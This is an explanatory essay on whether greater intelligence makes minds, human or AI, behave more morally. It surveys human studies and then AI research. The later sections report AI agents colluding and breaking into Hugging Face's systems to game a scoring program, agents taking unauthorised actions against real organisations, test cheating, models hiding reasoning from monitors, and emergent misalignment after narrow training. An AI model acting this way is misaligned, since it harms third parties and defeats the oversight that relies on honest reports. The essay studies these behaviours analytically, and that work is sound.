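The AI researcher Ben Goertzel once praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years, but he did not accept its author's later fears. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument. He therefore constructed one himself:

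1. Someone builds an advanced AI without a design that is provably Friendly.
2. It will probably improve itself very quickly until it far exceeds humans.
3. The vast majority of possible minds do not fit human values well enough to keep humans around and happy.
4. The resulting superintelligence will probably be one of these.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them. According to a reader of Caplan's blog, one of Goertzel's objections was that nobody designs AIs at random. This objection matters most for the last step, which follows only if the builders have little control over which mind they get. Most possible arrangements of a car's parts won't drive, but most cars do because people design them to. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that AI engineers, unlike car makers, do not understand how the parts of their machines work.

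In his 2016 reply to Yudkowsky's four-step argument for worrying about unfriendly AI, Caplan agreed that an AI could harm people without hating them, but doubted that AIs would gain ability as suddenly as Yudkowsky feared. He also thought that "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group, including humans, is automatically nice. To reach his conclusion, Yudkowsky would need the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice.

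Caplan is right about the logic, since most of us live near people who are not automatically nice and come to little harm. He also found the stronger premise plausible, but only because governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose. He thought these AIs would be no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. Because human error and passion have played such a large part in nuclear politics, he even thought a larger role for AIs might make things a little safer.

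Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking which of three things Caplan believed: that a machine wanting only paperclips would not be dangerous even if it were smarter than us, that it would be dangerous only if it were much smarter and would never become so, or that only a government would build such a machine, and only on purpose. Caplan's post had already suggested the third, but another reader noticed that this is hard to reconcile with his earlier concession that an AI can kill people without hating them, simply because they are made of useful atoms. If it can, someone could build a dangerous AI by accident.

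This seems to me the best objection to Caplan's position, though it doesn't address his doubts about sudden gains in ability. People who are not automatically nice are usually about as strong as their neighbours and depend on them for many things, but a superintelligence might be stronger than people and not depend on them. Yudkowsky declined to predict when AI would reach that point and claimed that nobody else could either. But he said he would be "pretty shocked" if an AI could match humans at everything a one-hour conversation can test and life was still normal two years later. People could check that prediction if they could agree on whether an AI had passed such a strict test.

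One of Caplan's readers gave each of Yudkowsky's four steps a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about a 6% chance of disaster, and concluded that we probably had nothing to worry about. But the steps are not independent, so he should not simply have multiplied them. For example, an AI that gains ability very quickly leaves its makers less time to notice and correct bad goals. Even a 6% chance would be reason to worry.

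## Intelligence and moral conduct in people

No superintelligence exists to study, but researchers have tested the intelligence of hundreds of thousands of people and compared the scores with their behavior. Higher scores are associated with less violent crime and, very weakly, with fewer antisocial traits. Researchers still dispute the causes, and there are good reasons to doubt that the same pattern would hold for a mind unlike ours.

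### Test scores and violent crime

Until 2007, nearly all Swedish men had to report for military service at 18 to 20, and the army tested their general cognitive ability. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with court records up to 2009. The scores ran from 1 to 9, with an average of 5. Among the brothers in the sample, men with no violent conviction scored 5.2 on average, and men with at least one scored 3.8. Conviction rates fell as scores rose across the whole scale, so the pattern did not come only from men with very low scores.

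A chaotic home could make a boy both more violent and worse at tests, so Frisell and colleagues compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing. They measured the link between test scores and convictions with a probit coefficient, which describes how far an underlying tendency to be convicted shifts with each extra point on the test. For full brothers, the coefficient was −0.19 when the researchers treated the men as unrelated individuals, but −0.10 when they compared each man with his own brother. For half-brothers, it was −0.13 if they grew up together and −0.16 if they grew up apart.

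For example, 6.6% of the full brothers had a violent conviction. If a man has that risk, the first coefficient implies a risk of about 3.0% for someone scoring two points higher, and the second implies about 4.4%.

Family background explains only part of the drop from −0.19 to −0.10. Brothers tend to have similar scores, so random errors, such as those caused by one brother sleeping badly before the test, can account for much of the gap between them and make any real effect look weaker. Frisell and colleagues calculated that with a reasonably reliable test, such errors alone would weaken the coefficient for full brothers to between −0.14 and −0.17. They concluded that background explains part of the link but not most of it. Even the rest of the link may not be an effect of intelligence, because brothers can also differ in their friends, schools and head injuries.

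Conviction records also include only the offenders whom the police catch. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 clever men and 100 out of 1,000 less clever men commit an assault. If the police catch 30 of the clever men and 60 of the others, the second group will have twice the conviction rate despite being equally violent. Differences in who gets caught are unlikely to explain the whole link, because earlier research that Frisell and colleagues cite also found it in self-reported crime. But clever offenders may also be better at judging what to leave out when they report their own crimes.

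The Swedish study covered offences such as assault, robbery and threats, but not fraud or embezzlement, which often require some skill. We can therefore learn little from it about whether intelligent people are more honest.

### Psychopathy and the dark triad

In 1941 the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley included "good intelligence" in his description of psychopaths, and films have since made the brilliant psychopath a familiar figure. Psychologists now mostly treat psychopathy as a set of traits, including callousness, impulsiveness and a readiness to manipulate others, that people have to different degrees.

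*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies with 46,784 participants. It reported correlations, which range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

| Trait or disorder | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy overall | −0.07 |
| Interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulativeness | 0.14 |
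| Affective traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse | −0.16 |
| Boldness | 0.15 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | −0.13 |
| Conduct disorder, a diagnosis given to children and adolescents | −0.11 |

These correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one trait that goes with variation in the other, and for psychopathy overall that share is about half of one percent. The results also varied widely between studies. The correlation was −0.19 in samples of women and −0.03 in samples of men, and the figure for men could easily be due to chance.

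The affective traits are the closest of these to indifference towards other people, and more intelligent participants had slightly less of them. They had slightly more of the interpersonal traits, such as charm and deceitfulness, but a later study did not confirm this. *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020) followed 292 men from a working-class area of London who had taken intelligence tests at the age of eight. Those with lower scores as boys were slightly more callous, impulsive and antisocial at 48, but the scores did not predict interpersonal traits. A German study, *Psychopathy, intelligence and conviction history*, found that people with strong interpersonal traits were more intelligent than those with strong antisocial traits, but less intelligent than people with little of either.

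Psychologists call psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold willingness to manipulate people) the "dark triad". In *A Meta-analytic Review of the Dark Triad–intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested the "evil genius" hypothesis, that highly intelligent people tend to be more exploitative, and the idea that less intelligent people turn to manipulation to make up for their disadvantage. Across 48 samples, they found no consistent relationship between intelligence and any of the three traits, so neither idea had much support. However, they left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, the people most likely to have extreme scores for psychopathy.

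Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, repeated the analysis with 143 studies, many of them of offenders. The correlation with intelligence was about −0.08 for psychopathy and 0.02 for both narcissism and Machiavellianism. Michels also pooled the original data from seven studies, covering 966 people. The correlation for psychopathy was −0.32 in the pooled data but only around −0.1 in most of the separate studies. One possible reason is that the people within each study were too similar for a strong link to show. Another is that pooling created the link. If one study recruited from a prison where intelligence scores were low and psychopathy was common, and another recruited where the reverse was true, combining them would produce a negative correlation even if neither group had one. Michels places more trust in the analysis of 143 studies.

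Sadism, the enjoyment of hurting people, is closer to malevolence than any of these traits. A manipulator, for example, may hurt people only to get what he wants. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and publishes its results online, found a correlation of −0.24 between IQ and sadism in a sample of 701 people. This is the strongest evidence here that intelligent people are less malevolent, but it comes from one sample. That sample also showed a correlation of −0.20 between IQ and narcissism, which did not appear in the two much larger analyses.

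Intelligence might also make people who already have bad motives more harmful. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors* (2019) investigated this in young violent offenders. The link between their interpersonal traits and their history of aggression varied slightly with their intelligence, but the model explained only 2.9% of the differences between them. This is a weak test, because the offenders who benefited most from their intelligence may never have been caught.

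### Cooperation in repeated games

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), by the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, comes closer to explaining why intelligent people might behave better, which correlations cannot show. The economists sorted participants into groups with higher and lower scores on a reasoning test, and the members of each group played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. In this game, two players both do well if they cooperate, but each can do better in a single round by betraying the other. Both kinds of group cooperated about equally at first. With practice, the higher-scoring groups came close to full cooperation, while cooperation declined in the lower-scoring groups.

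When the experimenters reduced the chance that a game would continue for another round, the higher-scoring groups no longer cooperated more than the others. This suggests that greater kindness does not explain why they cooperated more when another round was likelier.

An example with invented payoffs shows why the chance of another round matters to a selfish player. Suppose two players get 3 each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The selfish player's partner cooperates until he betrays her, then betrays him in every later round. If there is always a 75% chance of another round, he earns a total of 12 on average by cooperating throughout and 8 by betraying her from the start. If the chance is 25%, he earns 4 by cooperating and about 5.3 by betraying. A selfish player who understands the game will therefore cooperate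 when the chance is 75% and betray when it is 25%.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that intelligence helps people see when cooperation benefits them and stick to it, but much weaker evidence that it makes them care about their partners. In a later experiment, the same economists mixed higher-scoring and lower-scoring participants. The mixed groups cooperated more than the separate groups did on average, and the lower-scoring players gained much more than the higher-scoring players lost. But the higher-scoring players became less forgiving when paired with lower-scoring ones.

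### Ethics professors

Intelligence might improve conduct by helping people work out what is right. Professional ethicists spend their careers trying to do this, so if moral reflection reliably changes behaviour, they should behave better than their colleagues.

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred American professors, including ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments. They asked about behavior such as voting, calling one's mother, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and checked some answers against records or direct observation. Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the others.

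The clearest example was meat. About 60% of the ethicists said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of other professors, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The 37% might all have been among the ethicists who saw nothing wrong with eating meat, so the figures do not prove that any individual ethicist was a hypocrite. But if stricter views strongly affected what people eat, the ethicists should have eaten clearly less meat than the other groups.

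In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They also found that ethicists generally behaved no better than other professors. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and reported behaving better.

These studies compare professors with other professors, so they are about moral expertise, not intelligence. They also don't refute moral internalism, since an ethicist who thinks eating meat is wrong may feel some reluctance and still eat it. But they count against the idea that a mind that gets better at ethics will automatically behave much better.

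### Intellectuals under Nazism

Historical cases include people with far greater abilities than those in most experiments. In *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the example of academics in Nazi Germany to question how far the orthogonality thesis holds in practice. He accepts that some Nazis had doctorates and prestigious professorships, but thinks most of them were mediocrities who resented better colleagues. He says the greatest German scientists and mathematicians, such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, despised the movement, and he treats the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as interesting exceptions.

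Other examples are Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics before they led a campaign against "Jewish physics". They had done their best work long before the campaign, and Lenard in particular was bitter about Einstein's fame. But if we exclude scientists from the great because of their resentments, we are no longer measuring intelligence separately from character.

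The regime also decided in advance which scientists could support it. Many of the leading scientists in Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and they had reason to oppose the Nazis whatever their moral views. Leaving them out would make the sample fairer but also very small.

Highly intelligent people have taken part in atrocities. More than half of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Before the main Nuremberg trial, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to 21 of the defendants. Their average IQ was about 128, and Hermann Göring scored 138. These cases do not show that high intelligence makes terrible goals more likely, because people who rise to the top of almost any government tend to be cleverer than average. To test that, we would have to compare these men with the ministers and officials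 of less murderous governments.

Aaronson's claim, if correct, is about a rare kind of ability. A few dozen great scientists may also have shared something besides intelligence, such as a habit of following evidence or international friendships that made nationalism unattractive, and someone with the same ability could lack these.

### Extinctions without malice

Humans have also shown that intelligence can be destructive without malice. In 1741 a Russian expedition was shipwrecked near Kamchatka and found a huge, slow marine mammal, now called Steller's sea cow after Georg Steller, the naturalist who described it. Fur hunters who followed the expedition's route killed the animals for food, and by 1768 the species was extinct. The hunters did not hate sea cows and would probably have preferred the supply to last.

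The hunters who sailed to an island in search of fur were able to wipe out the sea cows because of their intelligence and the knowledge their society had accumulated, including how to build ships and harpoons. They lacked the foresight or the cooperation to stop in time. More intelligence might have helped with that, as it would have helped the ruler who caused a famine. People have since used science and treaties to protect whales, partly because many of them had come to care about whales. Better foresight alone would only have helped the hunters maintain a supply of sea cows to eat.

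### Whether the pattern extends to other minds

People who discuss AI online have argued about whether the orthogonality thesis is true even of humans. One of them pointed out that people with higher IQs commit less crime and violence, and complained that believers in the thesis ignore this research. Another answered that big rockets blow up less often than small ones, but that nobody should trust a rocket a hundred times bigger than any yet built merely because of its size. The first replied that big rockets are safer because their builders spend more on testing them, whereas nobody tests clever brains more carefully than other brains. This person argued that if intelligence and morality are unrelated in machines, something should explain why they are related in humans.

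This demand is reasonable, but the thesis is about which minds are possible, so a correlation among people does not contradict it. The correlation also has several plausible explanations.

Most people have selfish reasons to behave well, because they depend on others for food, work and company, and others can punish them. The repeated games suggest that intelligence makes people more responsive to these reasons, which a superintelligence might not have.

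People also have much the same evolved emotions. When a child gets better at understanding others, she usually already has some sympathy for them, and her new understanding informs that sympathy. Railton thinks learning about people and learning ethics are more deeply connected than this. But his evidence also comes from humans, so it is hard to separate the effects of intelligence from those of existing sympathy.

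The range of human intelligence is narrow compared with the gap between a human and a superintelligence. The top category on the Swedish test contained about the top 4% of men, so it put someone with an IQ of 127 together with the best mathematician in the country. The data don't show whether the trend continues above that level.

Even if we set these problems aside and extended the trend, it would offer little reassurance. A mind ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would have an IQ of 250, if the scale went that far. With a correlation of −0.07, its expected psychopathy score would be 0.7 standard deviations below average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people alive today already score lower than that, and some of them are presumably unkind.

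### Whether people expect intelligent machines to be moral

Many people seem to extend the pattern to machines anyway. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine experiments with 3,895 participants, mostly British, and registered their plans in advance. In one experiment, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. They were told that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI to be very high or very low in intelligence or in morality. Participants expected both Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral if they were highly intelligent. Contrary to the popular image of the evil genius, they also expected an immoral Tom to be especially unintelligent.

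In another experiment, 739 people rated the character before and after a scientific breakthrough greatly increased one of the two traits. When intelligence increased, Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and OmegaAI's rose by about 1.1.

These participants might have meant only that a cleverer machine would understand moral rules better, which is plausible. Myers and Everett therefore defined intelligence more narrowly for the next 715 participants, as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. They also asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm and help others. In one of these experiments, people again rated the character before and after an increase in intelligence. Ratings of competence rose by about 2.4 points for both characters. Ratings of motivation rose by about 0.8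 points for Tom and 1.7 for OmegaAI, even though participants had read nothing about OmegaAI's goals.

Myers and Everett asked another 365 people directly how a leap in intelligence would change the character. The participants again expected stronger moral motivation, by similar amounts for the man and the machine. So people may not always infer moral improvement from greater intelligence more readily for machines than for humans, but they did not infer it less readily for machines in any of these experiments. That would be expected if they thought intelligence improves people mainly because people have to live with one another.

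Participants may have assumed that a company able to build such a machine would also make it ethical. That assumption would be sensible for a real product but fits these experiments less well, because the breakthrough affected only intelligence. The studies also relied on short descriptions of imaginary characters, and people might judge a machine differently after working with it.

Higher intelligence made people trust the AI more, but it did not consistently make them less afraid of it. They thought the more intelligent machine was more dangerous in some experiments, less dangerous in others, and equally dangerous in the rest. Myers and Everett suggest that two expectations affect this fear in opposite ways. People expect a cleverer machine to be capable of more damage, but also to have less wish to do it. If so, people who rely on the second expectation will worry too little about a machine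 that does damage without wishing to, in the way the hunters harmed the sea cows.

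## Capability and misconduct in AI models

Researchers can test AI models in ways they cannot test people. They can copy a model, retrain the copy and ask both the same question hundreds of times. They can also compare larger and smaller versions of the same model. A model's size is the number of internal settings, called parameters, that training adjusts, and larger models are usually more capable. If intelligence by itself shaped what a mind wants, some sign of this should appear as models get larger.

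### Preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and made it choose one, swapping the order to cancel out any bias toward the first option. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they focused on the comparisons likely to be most informative.

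Preferences are incoherent if they run in a circle, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether each model's choices fitted a simple formula. It gives the probability that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y as

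Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ is the average value the model places on an outcome, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If x has an average value of 1, y has an average value of 0, and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they valued most over 60% of the time.

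A model's preferences can be coherent and still be bad. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, more capable models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, with a few exceptions. Models' attitudes to other kinds of power did not change with capability.

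Larger models also tended to choose against futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed. The argument for goal stability predicts this, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that current models resist such changes. A model that must answer "A" or "B" may express a preference it would never act on.

The models' preferences also became more alike as capability increased, even across different families of models. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models trained on much of the same text. Similarly, the better students learn history from one textbook, the more their answers will agree, including on any points the textbook gets wrong. To show that intelligence itself leads minds towards the same goals, one would need to find the same agreement among capable models that had learned from very different texts.

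### Failures in larger models

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a superintelligence would pursue a wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models fail in this way or more haphazardly. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

An archer whose arrows all land a foot to the left of the target has high bias, and one whose arrows scatter all around it has high variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its "error-incoherence". A model that scores 0 always fails in the same way, while one that scores 1 has no consistent tendency in its errors.

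The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from three leading models of 2025 and from Qwen3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less coherent their failures were. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But when they compared answers to the same question, the researchers found that the longer ones were still less coherent, though about as accurate.

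Size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models grew, their failures became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

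A larger model's failures can be less coherent without being more frequent. Suppose a small model has an error of 50, of which 30 comes from bias and 20 from variance, and a larger one has an error of 15, of which 5 comes from bias and 10 from variance. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises from 40% to 67%, even though the larger model has less bias and less variance.

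These results count against the idea that greater intelligence automatically makes a model pursue one goal single-mindedly. They are weaker evidence about whether its goals are stable, because the measure does not distinguish changing goals from unreliable skill. For example, a chess player who always wants to win may still lose each game in a different way.

The tasks also had well-defined right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers trained a very capable model on a badly chosen objective, most of its remaining error would come from consistently pursuing that objective.

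Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more coherent. Hägele and colleagues found the same on easy questions, but also found that larger models sometimes aren't more coherent. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked for one-letter answers. A model could be consistent about which outcome it prefers but erratic in a long attempt to bring that outcome about.

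### Malicious answers after narrow training

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small amount of extra training could make a model's answers malevolent. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the retrained model's answers to questions unrelated to code expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". It appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions they had chosen as interesting, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions they had registered in advance.

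The flawed code alone does not explain the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not occur when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented insecure code as educational. A teacher might show a student flawed code for good reasons, but someone who gives it to a customer without a warning is careless or hostile. The model seems to have picked up some of that carelessness or hostility.

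In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. One model, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They then compared activity inside GPT-4o before and after such training and found a few patterns that corresponded to unpleasant characters. They called the most influential one a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

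In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The models may therefore have learned malicious behavior from human writing.

Betley's experiment is some of the best evidence that intelligence does not fix a model's goals. Training on a few thousand examples made the same model talk like a helpful assistant or a villain, presumably without changing its intelligence much. This fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But the experiment also suggests that a model's apparent goals are linked. The researchers trained the model only to write insecure code, and it became much more broadly hostile. Someone who wanted a model that sabotaged code but was otherwise kind might struggle to produce one this way.

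It is less clear that the retrained model was malevolent in the strict sense. It may have been playing a villain, as an actor can play Iago without wanting to ruin anybody. But a model may have access to real tools, so playing a villain could still lead it to do real damage.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether larger models are better at resisting this kind of training. They repeated Betley's experiment with GPT-4o and 12 openly available models, training one version of each on secure code and another on insecure code. Both versions then completed 240 neutral sentences, and another AI scored the results from 0 to 10. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code version described making the person beg for their life and then shooting them.

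Only two of the 12 open models were consistently more hostile after training on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the gap between the two versions was 0.67. After training on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models tested became more hostile, and the correlation with size was 0.90. More recently, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reported misaligned answers in about 27% of cases after narrow training in medicine or sport and about 35% after training in finance.

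The larger models applied a bad lesson more widely, which is the opposite of what we might expect if intelligence drew models towards benevolence. However, the correlation for code depends heavily on the few largest models, and the effect is often avoidable. In five of the seven cases where insecure code caused it, Schreiber and Goldstein could prevent it by stopping the training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task.

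### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

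OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks, many of them impossible to solve within the rules. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. The agents believed that the program would check how they had reached their answers. It made no such check, so they could have cheated without the attack.

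The agents showed little sign of malice. Hugging Face was in their way, like the anthill that the builder paved over, or at least had something they wanted. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined in because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They behaved somewhat like the imagined community of AI copies that cooperate with one another and exploit everyone else.

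The agents' reasoning also bears on the claim that a mind that knows what is right will do it. An internalist could deny that the agents sincerely judged the attack to be wrong, but whatever moral knowledge they had was a weak safeguard.

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced their behaviour. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the huge volume of records, and they warn that its account may be too charitable.

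The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller incident in its own tests. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These are not 19 independent pieces of evidence, because they all came from 10 runs of the same challenge.

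Malice again seems an unlikely explanation. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI attributes the behaviour to an agent persistently pursuing the objective it was given.

### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In these attacks, the model tampered with programs that other people would install. No real people or organisations were involved.

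OpenAI, however, says its own tests show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation in which Astra received 34 serious warnings across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

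Both sets of results could be right. Most tasks give a model little reason to break the rules, so a model that behaves well on average may still behave badly in a few unusual situations where it has more reason to break them.

A rise in successful attacks may also reflect greater skill instead of worse goals. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Sol and Astra both try to attack in 30% of runs. If Sol succeeds in 20% of its attempts and Astra in 90%, Sol will complete attacks in 6% of runs and Astra in 27%. Astra would then be more dangerous than Sol but no more willing to attack.

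Tests of cheating show no clear trend either. The Decoder reports that AISI caught GPT-5.4 cheating in 14.1% of 475 cybersecurity test runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. If the later models were tested in about as many runs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The rates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, were 9.1% and 7.8%.

### Separating capability from other causes

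A newer model usually differs from an older one in its training as well as its capability. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they joined the attack so readily. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. AISI published its own examination of why Mythos 5 had misbehaved in October 2026.

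Safeguards and opportunities vary too. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block misuse of GPT-5.6 Sol, to measure the model's full ability. It had also given the agents internet access and, OpenAI points out, had not told them how they could use it. The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising". At OpenAI, some agents could run for many days. An older model that stopped after an hour would have had fewer chances to misbehave, and might have seemed better behaved for that reason alone.

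Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two models might each break the rules in 10% of the cases they believe are real and never in cases they recognise as tests. If the first recognises 20% of tests and the second recognises 80%, their measured rates will be 8% and 2%, although they would act identically in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and should be read alongside the findings on its awareness of being tested. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes hide its reasoning from monitors, mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. A lower rate of detected misconduct might therefore reflect either better behaviour or better concealment.

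To isolate the effect of capability on misconduct, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same text. They would then train two copies of each model further, rewarding one for kindness and the other for cruelty. They would have to test all the models with the same tools, safeguards, time and instructions, in situations that none of the models could distinguish from real use. They would count attempts to cause harm separately from successes, and repeat the training several times to rule out chance results.

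The table gives invented results for such an experiment. Each figure is the share of cases in which a model tries to harm someone.

| Further training | Small model | Large model, if intelligence improves goals | Large model, if intelligence has no effect on goals | Large model, if intelligence makes training more effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards kindness | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Rewards cruelty | 40% | 15% | 40% | 70% |

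AI companies mostly test models that they have trained to behave well, as in the first row. In that row, a large model behaves better than a small one whether intelligence improves its goals or only helps it learn what its trainers reward. Good behaviour in newer models, even if genuine, therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. The comparison in the second row could show this, because only the first explanation predicts that a large model will be less cruel than a small one after the same cruel training.

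Schreiber and Goldstein's study is the closest to this experiment, since it gave models of different sizes the same good and bad examples. The gap between the two versions was close to zero in the smallest models and 3.74 points out of 10 in DeepSeek-V3.1, a pattern that looks most like the last column. But the models came from four families with different earlier training, so size was not the only difference. They had also all learned from human writing, which had already given them both kind and cruel characters to imitate.
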